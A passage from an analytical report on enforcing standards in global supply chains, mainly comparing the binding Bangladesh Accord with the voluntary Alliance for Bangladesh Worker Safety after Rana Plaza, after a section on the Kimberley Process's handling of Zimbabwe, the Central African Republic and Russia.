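Zimbabwe exposed both weaknesses. Thousands of people came to dig at Marange, in the east of the country, after prospectors found diamonds there in 2006. The army drove them out in late 2008, and Human Rights Watch reported more than 200 deaths. A Kimberley Process mission visited in 2009 and recommended suspension, but that November the members instead agreed on a plan for improvements, with a monitor to supervise exports. Southern African governments backed Zimbabwe, while the United States, the EU and Canada pressed for tighter conditions. The deadlock lasted two years, apart from occasional supervised sales, until a meeting in Kinshasa in November 2011 cleared exports from approved companies at Marange.

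Global Witness, which had helped to create the Kimberley Process, left a month later, citing failures over Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe remained a member and chaired the scheme in 2023. Zimbabwe's defenders had a legal point, because the killers at Marange worked for a recognised government and the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that fund rebels. But if members can certify diamonds from such a place as conflict-free, the certificate does not mean what buyers think it means.

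The Central African Republic fitted the definition. A rebel coalition, the Seleka, seized the capital in March 2013, and the members suspended the country's exports that May. In 2014 UN investigators estimated that smugglers had taken out about 140,000 carats since the suspension. From 2015 the members began to allow exports from areas they judged to be under government control, and in November 2024 they lifted the remaining restrictions. The suspension probably lowered the price the rebels got, since smuggled stones sell at a discount, but it also left legal miners without buyers, much as the American boycott did in eastern Congo.

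Campaigners want the Kimberley Process to widen its definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by soldiers, police and private guards. Members discussed a wider definition for several years, but their meeting in Dubai in November 2025 ended without agreement. The 2003 definition was still in force when India took over as chair in January 2026.

Consensus explains much of this, but diamonds are also harder to check than ships. An inspector can start a ship's fire pump and see whether it works. In autumn 2025, inspectors in the Paris region checked how ships treat their ballast water and found the documents mostly in order, but some equipment out of service and some crews unfamiliar with it. A diamond carries no visible trace of who dug it up or who forced them to at gunpoint. A customs officer therefore has to rely on a certificate from the exporting government, which at Marange was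 the party accused of the abuse.

The two systems responded differently to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Paris MoU suspended Russia's maritime authority that May. In June, Russia and a handful of allies blocked the Kimberley Process from putting Russian diamonds on its agenda, and the stones kept their certificates. The G7 countries and the EU then imposed bans at their own borders. They banned diamonds imported directly from Russia in January 2024, and in March they began extending the ban to Russian stones cut and polished elsewhere. To enforce the second ban, customs officers need to know where a polished stone was mined, which Kimberley certificates don't record.

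## Voluntary programmes against binding ones: the Alliance and the Accord compared

Between 2013 and 2018, two groups of foreign buyers sent engineers into Bangladeshi clothing factories to look for the same dangers. The Accord's brands had signed a contract that unions could enforce against them, which the members of the Alliance, led by Walmart and Gap, had refused to sign. Comparing the two programmes is the closest available test of whether binding terms matter, although the groups also differed in other ways.

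### The members' case

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety grew from 17 companies to 29, including Target, Costco and Macy's, which together accounted for most of North America's clothing imports from Bangladesh. The members rejected arbitration but accepted much of the Accord's method. Under their *Members Agreement*, engineers would inspect every supplier for fire, electrical and structural dangers within a year, and factories would then repair the problems found.

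The members expected to do this work quickly, in a way they described as "results-focused and non-bureaucratic". In July 2014 the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (2014) announced that it had inspected all its factories and trained a million workers in fire safety, close to the deadline it had set a year earlier.

Members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety put in more money per factory than Accord brands did. The largest members paid $1 million a year, twice the maximum for an Accord brand. Fourteen months after its launch, the Alliance put its members' commitments at nearly $50 million for a safety fund and another $100 million in affordable finance for repairs. The safety fund alone came to more than $70,000 per factory over five years, about double the Accord's budget per factory.

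The members' last argument was that safety in Bangladesh's factories was ultimately the responsibility of its government and people, and that foreign buyers should help them take charge of it. That view does not fit easily with an enforceable duty owed by a foreign brand to a union federation.

Christy Hoffman of UNI accused Walmart of "bringing their discount practices to factory safety". Five years later, Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu (2018) concluded in *Five Years After Rana Plaza* that the Alliance had worked much as the Accord had. They wrote for a centre at New York University's business school that calls its own approach pro-business, but the record on inspections and repairs mostly supports their conclusion.

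### Two sets of rules

The Alliance's agreement was also a contract, governed by New York law, but it differed from the Accord in who could enforce it. The members gave no rights to outsiders and waived all claims against one another, so a complaint about a breach could go only through the Alliance's bylaws. If Gap had ignored a dangerous factory, neither a union nor Walmart could have sued Gap under the agreement.

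A company that quit the Alliance within two years owed the rest of its five years of fees, and one that quit later owed an extra year's. A top-tier member that left after one year, having paid two years in advance, would have owed another $3 million. But a company that stopped buying from Bangladesh altogether could leave on six months' notice for little more than its first two years' fees, and the Alliance would not announce its departure. Alliance members did not promise to keep up their orders, whereas the Accord's brands had to do so for the first two years.

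Clause 22 of the Accord required brands to make repairs affordable. Alliance members could lend to their suppliers, but membership did not require it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) objected that neither programme firmly obliged brands to pay for repairs. That criticism slightly understates the obligation in clause 22 as written.

Few factories took Alliance loans. Walmart offered $50 million in loan guarantees, but its head of responsible sourcing told Barrett and colleagues that factories had turned to local finance after some initial interest. An Accord manager described the same preference among the Accord's suppliers. The Alliance estimated the average cost of repairing a factory at $250,000 to $350,000, so $100 million would have covered about half the cost for 650 factories. The Alliance did offer finance faster, as claimed, but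 it is doubtful that owners received it faster.

Unions held half the votes on the Accord's steering committee but had no seat on the Alliance's board. The Alliance relied instead on a telephone helpline and elected committees inside the factories. In April 2014, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement, Amendment 1* added a right to refuse dangerous work, which the Accord had included from the start. Fewer than a third of the Alliance's factories had working safety committees by the end, 181 in all according to Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*.

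Alliance members chose their inspectors from an approved list, while the Accord's brands shared one inspectorate. The Alliance promised to publish each factory's repair progress every month. But The Pump Handle's *Global capitalism undermines progress in Bangladesh* (2017), a critical article, reported that the Alliance had stopped issuing progress reports, leaving the status of some 250 factories unknown. If that is right, the Alliance broke its promise, and nobody outside it could make it comply.

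### Repairs and terminations

Each programme counted its own repairs, and journalists and campaigners reported the figures. The 2018 figures come from Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* and PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*. The Alliance's final figure comes from its last annual report, as reported in The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). The Clean Clothes Campaign gave the Accord's figure for the following April.

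| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered, 2018 | about 1,600 | 666 |
| Dangers repaired, spring 2018 | 84% | 90% |
| Dangers repaired, about a year later or at closure | 89% (April 2019) | 93% (November 2018) |
| Factories cut off by spring 2018 | 96 | 168 |

The voluntary programme has a slightly higher repair rate, but the last row explains part of its lead. When a programme cuts off a factory, that factory's unrepaired dangers are no longer counted. By its closure the Alliance had cut off 178 factories, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That was between a fifth and a quarter of its suppliers, depending on whether the usual total of 600 to 700 includes them. If those factories had repaired half their dangers before they left, the Alliance's rate for every factory it started with would be about 82% to 84%, not 93%. The same correction would lower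 the Accord's rate by much less, because it had cut off only about one factory in twenty.

The high number of terminations also counts in the Alliance's favour. Its members carried out their threat to drop suppliers several times as often as the Accord's brands, in proportion to the number of suppliers, though no contract with a union required them to. The result for workers was more mixed, since a factory that loses its American customers may keep operating in the same dangerous building.

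Repairs under the Alliance ran late. Two years before the July 2018 deadline, factories had finished only 55% of their high-priority work, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Alliance tracks progress in third annual report*. The Alliance had said it would suspend any factory still behind at the deadline. In November 2018, a tenth of the items most critical to life safety were unfinished, and 428 factories had completed their original plans.

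The Accord's later figures show how much a repair rate depends on which dangers have been recorded. IndustriALL's *Legally binding Accord delivers safer workplaces* (2025) gave a rate of 92%, and the International Accord now gives 81%. The fall does not necessarily mean that factories got worse. The programme had recorded about 130,000 dangers by 2018 and has now recorded more than 297,000, as its engineers have gone back to old factories and taken on new ones and new hazards. The Alliance's rate will stay at 93% because its engineers have stopped inspecting.

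Some factories also supplied members of both programmes. Babylon Garments, which finished its repairs by 2018, supplied Accord members H&M, Inditex and Tesco as well as Alliance member Walmart. Nobody can say which customer's threat persuaded the owner to make the repairs. Unions objected that American buyers benefited from work they had not committed to. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018), Jenny Holdcroft of IndustriALL accused brands that did not sign the Accord of "getting a free ride".

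Factories that neither programme covered did far worse. Devex reported that in February 2018 the government was working with 754 of them, and only 14% had fixed more than half of their problems. These factories lacked big Western customers and probably had less money, so the gap overstates what buyers achieved, but it is still much wider than the gap between the Accord and the Alliance.

### Deaths before and after

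Barrett and colleagues count more than 500 Bangladeshi garment workers killed in fires and building collapses between 2005 and 2012. The Rana Plaza collapse then killed more than twice as many in one morning. Their centre counted 139 accidents from 2013 to 2017, 130 of them fires. Serious accidents, those with more than five deaths or at least ten injuries, fell from 17 in the first year to between two and five a year after that.

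These counts cover the whole industry, including dye works and spinning mills, and do not separate the Accord's factories from the Alliance's, so no published figure shows which programme saved more lives.

Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because a few disasters account for most of the deaths. Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, used the records of two labour organisations to count at least 128 deaths in the year before Rana Plaza, 112 of them in the Tazreen fire. A programme could go five years without a disaster through luck, and an otherwise effective one could have a terrible accident, as the Accord did when a boiler exploded at Multifabs.

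### An experiment inside the Alliance

Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, ran the only known published randomised experiment on either programme's enforcement. It appeared in *Econometrica* (Boudreau 2024). The Alliance paid part of the cost, but its members did not design the study or choose the outcomes, and no sponsor could veto publication.

The experiment concerned safety committees. In 2013 Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to set up a committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee had to assess the factory's risks every three months. Owners resisted, and the state hardly enforced the rule. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its suppliers and introduced the programme in batches, which made an experiment possible.

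In 2017, as each batch of factories became ready, Boudreau randomly picked half to start the programme at once and left the rest to wait until the study ended. This put 41 factories in the programme and 43 in the comparison group, with nearly 92,000 workers in total. The factories did not know which group they were in.

Four committee members from each chosen factory had two days of training. The committee then wrote an action plan and had to email evidence to the Alliance within days of each step. This close monitoring lasted six months, and a factory that failed repeatedly could be suspended by all 29 buyers.

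Researchers visited every factory three times, before the programme and roughly five and ten months later. They interviewed 20 randomly chosen workers, checked documents, and on the later visits inspected the factory floor for safety measures such as machine guards and protective equipment. Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them over building repairs, which left 80.

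At the first visit, all but one of the factories formally had a committee, but only 15% of committees had ever assessed a risk. Five months later, 56% of the committees in the programme had done so, compared with 15% in the comparison group. An index of compliance with the law rose by 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and an index of safety and awareness rose by 0.15. Boudreau calls the safety gains small.

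Visits to factory clinics fell by 15% to 16%, though only 62 factories had usable records and the result could be chance. Recorded injuries, mainly minor ones, rose slightly, but this could also be chance. Boudreau expected a rise, because a better committee encourages workers to report injuries they would once have kept quiet about.

Wages and jobs each fell by 1.5% or less, well within the range of chance. Productivity did not clearly change, and the results rule out a fall of more than about 3%. The prices exporting factories received did not rise either, so buyers do not seem to have paid for the improvement.

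The average gains came mostly from the better-managed factories. Boudreau divided the sample by how often managers met with their workers about production. In the better-managed half, compliance rose by 0.42 standard deviations and safety by 0.24. In the other half, the gains were 0.12 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero, and workers reported lower job satisfaction. The statistical evidence for a difference between the halves is strong for compliance and weaker for safety. Outside enforcement seems to need managers who can respond to it.

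Ten months after the start, when the close monitoring had ended, the gain in compliance remained. The safety gain had shrunk to about half and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the comparison factories had improved too.

The programme had no measurable effect on building repairs, the work most likely to prevent another Rana Plaza. Many of the remaining repairs were expensive, and a committee of workers and managers could not pay for them.

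Boudreau's visits also found errors in the Alliance's records. By the second visit, 13 of the 36 committees that had begun the programme had not assessed their factory's risks, yet the Alliance's files showed that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. These errors do not discredit the Alliance's repair figures, which rested on engineers' inspections, but they are a reason not to rely on evidence that a factory sends in by email. An AI agreement that relied on forms from deployers abroad would have the same weakness.

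### What the experiment says about binding terms

No union could have taken an Alliance member to arbitration for neglecting the safety committees, but the buyers enforced the law anyway, and factories responded. Buyer pressure can therefore work without an enforceable contract, which weakens the stronger claims made for the Accord.

But the experiment varied how closely buyers watched their factories and left the buyers' duties unchanged. Every factory in the study supplied the same 29 companies, all willing participants. Unions wanted arbitration for cases where a brand stops caring whether its supplier makes repairs because they are slow or expensive or the public has lost interest. A ten-month study of cooperative buyers cannot show how often that happens, or whether the threat of arbitration prevents it.

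The Alliance also does not show what a voluntary programme would do on its own, because the Accord may have set the standard that it had to match. Anner points to more than two decades of voluntary programmes that left garment workers with poor conditions and repeated violations of their rights. The Alliance did much better than those, but its members set it up within weeks of refusing the Accord, while unions and journalists were comparing the two.

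### Who paid for safer factories

Boudreau found no loss of wages from safety committees, which are cheap. But repairs can cost $250,000 or more, and an owner whose buyers won't pay more may try to recover the money from workers. The economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath looked for signs of this across the industry in a 2019 working paper, which they summarised on VoxEU, a site for economic research.

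The study used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey between 2003 and 2016 to compare garment workers with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other industries chosen to match the garment industry's earlier wages and conditions. It used separate controls for men and women. It attributed any gap that opened between the garment industry and its control after Rana Plaza to the reforms and the international attention.

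Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, and apparently by more for women, though that difference could be chance. Women's wages were 20% higher than expected in 2013, but no different in 2015 and 25% lower in 2016. The article also gives an average gain of 18% for women relative to men, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures. Men's wages hardly changed. By 2016, women were also working 3.4 hours more a week and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract.

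Bossavie and colleagues suggest that factories may have covered part of the cost of better conditions by reducing women's wages and job security. The pattern is consistent with this, but the evidence that wages fell comes from a single survey year. Their estimate also combines everything that happened to the industry after April 2013, including the Accord, the Alliance, a 77% rise in the minimum wage, and buyers' new caution about subcontractors, so it cannot show whether either programme lowered anyone's pay. It does suggest that repair rates leave out some losses to workers, and that a study ending in 2013 would have reached a much more favourable conclusion than one ending in 2016.

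### After the Alliance closed

The Alliance closed on 31 December 2018, as its members had planned. It handed its training programme and helpline to local partners, and most members said they would keep monitoring factories together through a Bangladeshi organisation, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Boudreau reports that 22 of the 29 members joined this organisation, Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023 and still required factories to run safety committees.

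Nobody outside the other seven companies could require them to finish what the Alliance had begun, though some may have had good programmes of their own or stopped buying from Bangladesh. About 200 factories had not completed their original repair plans when the Alliance closed, and nobody appears to have published how many did so later. The Accord also lost members between contracts, but anyone can still look up the repair plans of the factories it covers.

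Several former Alliance members later supported the Life and Building Safety Initiative, which applies building standards to clothing and household-goods factories in Cambodia, India and Vietnam. The voluntary model has reached more new countries than the Accord, which has expanded only to Pakistan. American retailers still resisted binding terms when the Accord came up for renewal, according to *Retailers and unions extend legally-binding worker safety accord in Bangladesh*.

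### Evidence that would separate the causes

Factories in Bangladesh became safer while buyers were threatening to drop them, journalists were watching, the state was closing some buildings, and some brands faced arbitration. Separating the effects of these pressures would take repair records for individual factories, sorted by whether each one supplied Accord brands, Alliance members, both or neither. Independent engineers would need to recheck a sample, including factories the programmes had cut off, against a single list of hazards. Comparing factories of similar size, age and ownership would account for some of the differences between the groups. Factories that supplied neither Accord brands nor Alliance members would give a rough measure of what public attention and state inspections achieved without the buyers.

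The Alliance's closure offers another test. If binding terms mainly keep brands committed after public attention fades, safety should have worsened after 2018 at factories that had only Alliance customers, compared with similar factories under the Accord. If safety held up just as well at the Alliance factories, that would be strong evidence in favour of voluntary programmes.

The two arbitrations would provide the most direct test of whether the threat of a hearing moved brands. If it did, repairs at factories supplying the accused brands should have sped up after the unions' notices in 2016, and by more than at other Accord factories. If repairs also sped up at other brands' suppliers, that might mean the cases had frightened everyone or that deadlines were approaching. The Accord's staff have the repair dates and know which brand bought from which factory, but outside researchers could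 not run the comparison because the accused brands' names are still secret.

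## Whether garment production moved away after the Accord

The safety programmes made it more expensive to run a garment factory in Bangladesh, and foreign buyers could avoid the added cost by ordering from another country. Three economists calculate that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with over a million fewer garment jobs than it would otherwise have had. French customs records show that importers bought more from Bangladesh after the disaster. Both findings can be true, because an industry can export more clothes and still employ fewer people than it would have done.

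### A synthetic Bangladesh

Nobody can observe how many people would work in Bangladesh's garment industry if Rana Plaza had not collapsed. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates the number with a synthetic control, the method also used in the study of garment workers' pay. It compares Bangladesh's garment industry with a weighted average of other countries' industries that grew in step with it before 2013, for example 60% of one country's figure plus 40% of another's. If Bangladesh then falls behind that average, the method attributes the gap to the events of 2013.

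On this measure, Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. Peng and Powell (2024), in *Sweatshop Boycotts*, estimate the shortfall in workers at about 1.13 million. They weigh it against the lives that safer factories may have saved, and argue that a reasonable person could judge the boycott of unsafe factories wrong.

Powell's own article for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, describes the loss as a shortfall against expected growth, so the estimate does not mean that a million people were dismissed. The 1.13 million is 28.3% of 4 million, the usual figure for the industry's workforce, so the calculation implies that the workforce would otherwise have grown to about 5.1 million.

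Peng and Powell describe several ways jobs could have disappeared. Factories outside the Accord and the Alliance could lose customers, and factories inside them could lose orders for failing to make repairs. Owners facing higher costs could buy machines instead of hiring. Buyers could also move to other countries. Only this last change is relocation abroad, and the estimate does not show how much of the shortfall it caused. The estimate also does not isolate the Accord's effect. Peng and Powell say it covers the overall reaction to the disaster, including the Alliance and unorganised boycotts.

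### The numbers behind the estimate

The most damaging criticism concerns the study's employment data for Bangladesh. Pervin (2023), in a garment-factory chapter of the doctoral thesis *Labor Market Effects of Public Sector Hiring Policies*, points out that the figures came from the factory owners' association, BGMEA, by way of the central bank. The figure is exactly 4 million workers in every year from 2011–12 to 2017–18, almost certainly a round number that nobody updated. If so, the whole shortfall in jobs comes from growth in the comparison countries, and the study does not really measure what happened to employment in Bangladesh.

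The factory counts have a different problem, which is that the association's records are poor. The counts fall from 5,600 in 2012–13 to 4,222 a year later, then recover to 4,621 by 2018–19. The count dropped by about a quarter in the first year, when the Accord had barely begun inspecting and its staff had cut off hardly any factories. Some owners surely closed in the turmoil after Rana Plaza, but Anner and Bair (2016), in *The Bulk of the Iceberg*, report that the association had no regular procedure for removing closed factories from its membership list, which doubles as a voter roll for its elections. The list still included the five factories destroyed at Rana Plaza.

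Government business registers recorded 5,196 garment establishments with at least ten workers in 2009 and 5,249 in 2019. The number could have risen and fallen in between, but a permanent loss of a third of the factories is hard to believe unless the industry would otherwise have grown very fast.

The choice of comparison countries matters too. Pervin objects that no other country makes and exports ready-made clothes on a scale equivalent to Bangladesh's. Also, if an order moved from Bangladesh to one of the comparison countries, it would be counted twice, lowering Bangladesh's actual figure and raising the synthetic one, so the gap would overstate Bangladesh's loss.

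A synthetic control also cannot separate the effect of the 77% rise in the minimum wage from the effects of other changes that followed the collapse. Peng and Powell cite research on Indonesia in the 1990s, where a doubling of the real minimum wage cut manufacturing employment by 12% to 36%. If Bangladesh responded similarly, the wage rise alone could account for much of the shortfall.

### Fewer workers in the old garment districts

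Pervin tried to avoid the association's figures by using censuses and business registers to compare sub-districts where the garment industry dominated with the rest of the country. Between 2001 and 2011, employment grew much faster in the garment areas. Between 2009 and 2019, the number of registered manufacturing jobs and establishments fell there and rose elsewhere. These results support Grier and colleagues' claim that the safety drive reduced employment, and they don't depend on the figure of 4 million.

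The evidence that garment production left Bangladesh is weaker. Clothing exports kept rising and reached $33 billion by 2019, according to The Nation's *Sweatshops Won't Help the World's Poor, but Unions Could*. The national number of garment establishments hardly changed, so if the garment areas lost factories, other parts of the country probably gained them. The Accord pushed some factories to move within the country. Peng and Powell report that by January 2020 it had issued closure orders to 156 of the 1,645 factories it had inspected, and that about as many had relocated.

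Pervin's explanation is that owners replaced workers with machines. Planned imports of garment machinery rose from $423 million in 2012–13 to $929 million in 2016–17. Mechanization would let exports grow without job growth, but the higher minimum wage gave owners at least as much reason to buy machines as the Accord's safety requirements did. Mergers explain less, because although larger firms in Dhaka were more likely to survive, the average size of a garment firm did not change significantly over the decade. It should have risen if big factories had absorbed many small ones.

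The losses fell mainly on newer businesses. The decline was smaller when Pervin left out establishments less than six years old in each register. The safety rules may therefore have done more to stop factories from opening than to close existing ones.

### What French importers did

Koenig and Poncet (2022), in *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, used monthly French customs records of each company's clothing imports to examine where buyers went. The study's 2019 working paper, *Reputation and (un)fair trade*, follows from 2010 to 2015 the 1,095 firms that imported from Bangladesh in 2013. Nine of them belonged to companies on a Clean Clothes Campaign list of 29 linked to the factories in Rana Plaza. These nine accounted for 14% of France's clothing imports from Bangladesh.

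French buyers as a group did not leave Bangladesh after the collapse. Across all 1,095 firms, the volume of clothing from Bangladesh rose by 23% relative to clothing from other countries.

Koenig and Poncet compared how the nine named importers' purchases from Bangladesh and from other countries changed after the collapse, and set the result against the same comparison for other firms. By this combined measure, the nine bought 37% less from Bangladesh. Much of that gap reflects growth at the other importers. Compared only with their own purchases from other countries, their purchases from Bangladesh fell about 15%, which could be due to chance. They imported from Bangladesh as often as before but in smaller quantities, and their total clothing imports did not drop.

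The gap opened in June 2013 and lasted about two years. Losing five factories out of thousands cannot explain it, since a brand could have found another supplier in Bangladesh within weeks or months. A further check also supported the result. When the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen importers in place of the named ones, the average effect was zero.

The nine made up the difference mainly in Portugal, Morocco and Turkey. Relative to other importers and other sources, their purchases from Portugal rose by about 74%, from Morocco by 31% and from Turkey by 20%. The researchers found no clear change in purchases from China, India, Vietnam or Pakistan. The published article reports gains for four countries, all outside Asia and nearer to France.

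The brands moved orders to countries that French shoppers would probably consider safer, and where garment workers cost more. Critics of strict rules usually predict the opposite, a move to cheaper countries with weaker inspections. In a summary of the research, Koenig and Poncet (2021) conclude that the brands probably moved the orders to protect their reputations. A consumer boycott is a less likely explanation, because shoppers would have had to reject Bangladeshi clothes from these companies alone and then favour clothes from a few Mediterranean countries and Portugal. Campaigners had asked the brands to stay, so the shift was not a victory for them. It resembles, on a much smaller scale, the electronics companies' withdrawal from central Africa.

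The same pattern appears when countries are compared. Koenig and Poncet (2019), in *Social responsibility scandals and trade*, found that total imports from Bangladesh kept rising from 2010 to 2016, but that trade with Bangladesh suffered in the countries whose brands activists had named.

The working paper also tested the Accord's effect separately. After adjusting for connections to Rana Plaza, it found that companies that signed by mid-May 2013 did not buy detectably more or less from Bangladesh than other importers. The margin of error allows for anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly a third, but if the contract had driven large numbers of signatories out of the country, French customs data would show it.

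Customs data cannot settle the dispute with Grier and colleagues, though, because the sample includes only firms that were already buying from Bangladesh in 2013. It omits any retailer that might have started buying there in 2014 but chose Vietnam instead, and the synthetic control tries to measure that kind of lost growth.

### Subcontractors outside the inspections

Work can also escape inspection without leaving the country if a supplier quietly passes an order to a factory that nobody checks. The Accord required brands to list subcontractors, but a brand can list only the ones it knows about.

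Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, a report from New York University's business school, argued that this hidden part of the industry was very large. In June 2015 their surveyors walked every street of two sub-districts of Dhaka and found 479 factories. Informal subcontractors, registered with neither the government nor a trade association, made up 32% of these, and 91% of them made at least some goods for export. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly also counted more than 7,000 export factories nationwide. The Accord and the Alliance covered 27% of those, which left almost three million workers outside both programmes.

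Anner and Bair found that the database included closed factories, duplicates under different spellings, factories that sold only within Bangladesh, and a data-entry error that added more than 335,000 workers. They estimated that it overstated the number of factories by at least 2,000. They put the industry's workforce at 3.85 million, not 5.1 million, and calculated that the Accord and the Alliance covered 71.4% of these workers, or 89.1% with the government's own inspection programme included. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016) disputed many of these criticisms and stood by its count of 7,000 factories.

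Anner and Bair make the stronger case on the number of workers. The two sides disagree less about coverage than their tone suggests, because the inspected factories were much larger than the rest, and a programme can reach a minority of factories but most of the workforce. The informal workshops averaged 55 workers. Anner and Bair estimate that these workshops employed under about 2% of export workers, which could still mean more than 70,000 people in buildings that no engineer had visited.

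The disagreement also matters for the synthetic Bangladesh, because the two workforce estimates differ by 1.25 million people, more than the shortfall that Grier and colleagues report.

The two counts each describe a single moment, so they can't show whether the inspections increased subcontracting. In Pervin's registers, establishments with ten or eleven workers, the smallest included, employed 0.3% of garment workers in 2009 and 0.4% in 2019. That rules out a large shift into tiny registered workshops, but the registers don't cover unregistered ones. Anner and Bair point out that brands and trade associations policed subcontracting more closely after 2013, making it harder for small unauthorised factories to survive. Hidden production may therefore have shrunk, though nobody has measured it.

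### Why most of the work stayed

Low wages are probably the main reason garment production stayed in Bangladesh. BIGD's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), from a research institute at BRAC University in Dhaka, describes garment workers' pay as among the lowest in the world, hardly enough for food or rent. Repairs cost little compared with the savings from such low wages. By the figures Peng and Powell cite, the Alliance's factories had about 900 workers each. The Alliance's estimate of the average repair bill, spread over five years, therefore comes to roughly $5 or $6 a month per worker. A buyer that left to avoid this cost would have gained only if it found a country where wages were nearly as low.

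Buyers also avoided much of the cost. The prices they paid fell after Rana Plaza, and factory owners, and possibly women workers, bore a good part of it instead. This helped keep orders in Bangladesh, but it is an uncomfortable explanation for supporters of the Accord, because more brands might have left if they had paid in full.

Acting together probably helped too, because when more than 200 brands apply the same rules, none can undercut the others by using a dangerous factory in Dhaka. Joint action does less to stop a brand from ordering in another country, where the Accord did not then apply. But Bangladesh was the second-largest clothing exporter after China, and in 2013 it supplied nearly one in five of the T-shirts and men's shirts arriving in France. Few countries could have taken over that volume quickly.

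There is little evidence that the two-year promise to maintain orders had an effect. All nine named importers had signed the Accord by September 2013, and their purchases from Bangladesh still fell behind everyone else's. They may still have kept the promise, which required them only to hold their orders with their main suppliers steady. The promise probably required no change from most other signatories, since French imports from Bangladesh were rising anyway. It would have mattered most in a slump. The promise lapsed in May 2015 and the customs data stop that December, so the data cover only seven months in which signatories were free to cut their orders.

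## What made companies sign

Unions had been offering companies a very similar contract to the Accord for more than a year before Rana Plaza collapsed, but only PVH and Tchibo had accepted it. Most of the Accord's first brands signed within a month of the collapse.

### The contract before the collapse

The negotiations grew out of the fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in February 2010. An international federation of textile unions, which later merged into IndustriALL, drew up safety proposals with Bangladeshi unions, and four campaign groups published them as a list of demands that April. According to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, the groups were already asking for expert inspections of multi-storey factories, published reports and income for workers displaced by repairs. Gap, Walmart, H&M, Inditex and other buyers attended a meeting in Dhaka, but a second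 meeting in December produced hardly any concrete plans. Less than two weeks later, a fire killed 29 people at That's It Sportswear, a factory that supplied both Gap and PVH.

In April 2011 unions, brands and factory owners discussed a draft agreement. The owners' associations and the brands' representatives did not help revise it as they had promised, so the unions and campaigners continued talks separately with Gap and PVH, and later with Tchibo. Gap contributed to the text during 2011 but would not sign it. PVH signed in March 2012 and Tchibo in September. In October Gap announced its own safety programme, with no role for unions and no commitment on prices.

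The two campaign groups took part in these talks, and Gap might describe its reasons differently. Still, only two companies had signed when Alford (2013) wrote *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* two days after the collapse.

Alford describes a contract with most of the Accord's main features, including binding arbitration and the $500,000 cap on each company's yearly fee. Unions and companies would each appoint four members of an oversight committee and jointly choose a ninth. Labour groups estimated that paying factories about 3% more each year would cover the repairs. Gap therefore knew about the arbitration clause before rejecting it in May 2013.

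The contract's programme would start only when at least four major buyers had signed. Between September 2012 and April 2013 the unions asked other companies to join, but none did, even after the Tazreen fire in November. In December Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed their own plan and asked the German development agency GIZ to coordinate it. The plan included safer buildings, training and the closure of dangerous premises. It did not guarantee workers access to inspection results or set out consequences for factories that refused repairs. Buyers would make no commitments on prices or orders, and nobody could take them to arbitration.

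### Three weeks in 2013

When Rana Plaza fell on 24 April, the two camps had already arranged to meet in Geneva on 29 April to see whether they could merge their plans. At the meeting, unions and companies set up a committee to write a joint text by 5 May, but its members could not agree on the unions' main principles. On 5 May the unions instead issued their own contract, now called the Accord, with changes to meet some of the companies' concerns. They gave companies ten days to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, announced on the morning of 13 May that it would sign, and almost 40 others followed within days. By 4 July the Accord had 67 company signatories.

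A disaster was not enough by itself to make companies sign. The fires at Garib & Garib, That's It Sportswear and Tazreen killed about 160 people, yet after three years of work by the unions, only two companies had signed. Rana Plaza killed about seven times as many people in one morning, which made it much harder for brands to say that their own audits were enough.

It mattered that the unions already had a contract drafted, because the companies had an alternative ready. If the unions had started drafting on 24 April, the brands could have adopted the GIZ plan, which had no arbitration clause, while the public was still watching. The Alliance supports this reading, since companies that refused arbitration still agreed on inspections within weeks. The unions probably gained enforceable terms from their two years of drafting, since inspections of some kind would have followed anyway.

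H&M's decision to sign probably helped too. A company that signed in 2012 would have paid for repairs while its competitors paid nothing, and the programme might never have started. Once H&M, the biggest buyer, had signed, smaller brands risked much less by following.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Identifying what distinguished the signatories requires comparing them with companies that did not sign. Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, made this comparison using American customs records from parts of 2011 to 2015. They identified 1,356 companies that had received shipments of clothing from Bangladesh and could therefore have joined the Accord or the Alliance. Only 52 of these companies, or their parents, did so, with 24 in the Accord and 29 in the Alliance. Fruit of the Loom was in both.

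They then estimated how much each of four traits changed the likelihood of joining while the other three stayed the same.

| Trait | Joining the Accord | Joining the Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in the United States | 85% less likely | no clear difference |
| Shares traded on a stock market | about 3 times as likely | about 15 times as likely |
| Large rather than small importer from Bangladesh | about twice as likely | more than 3 times as likely |
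| A brand or retailer that shoppers know | more likely | more likely |

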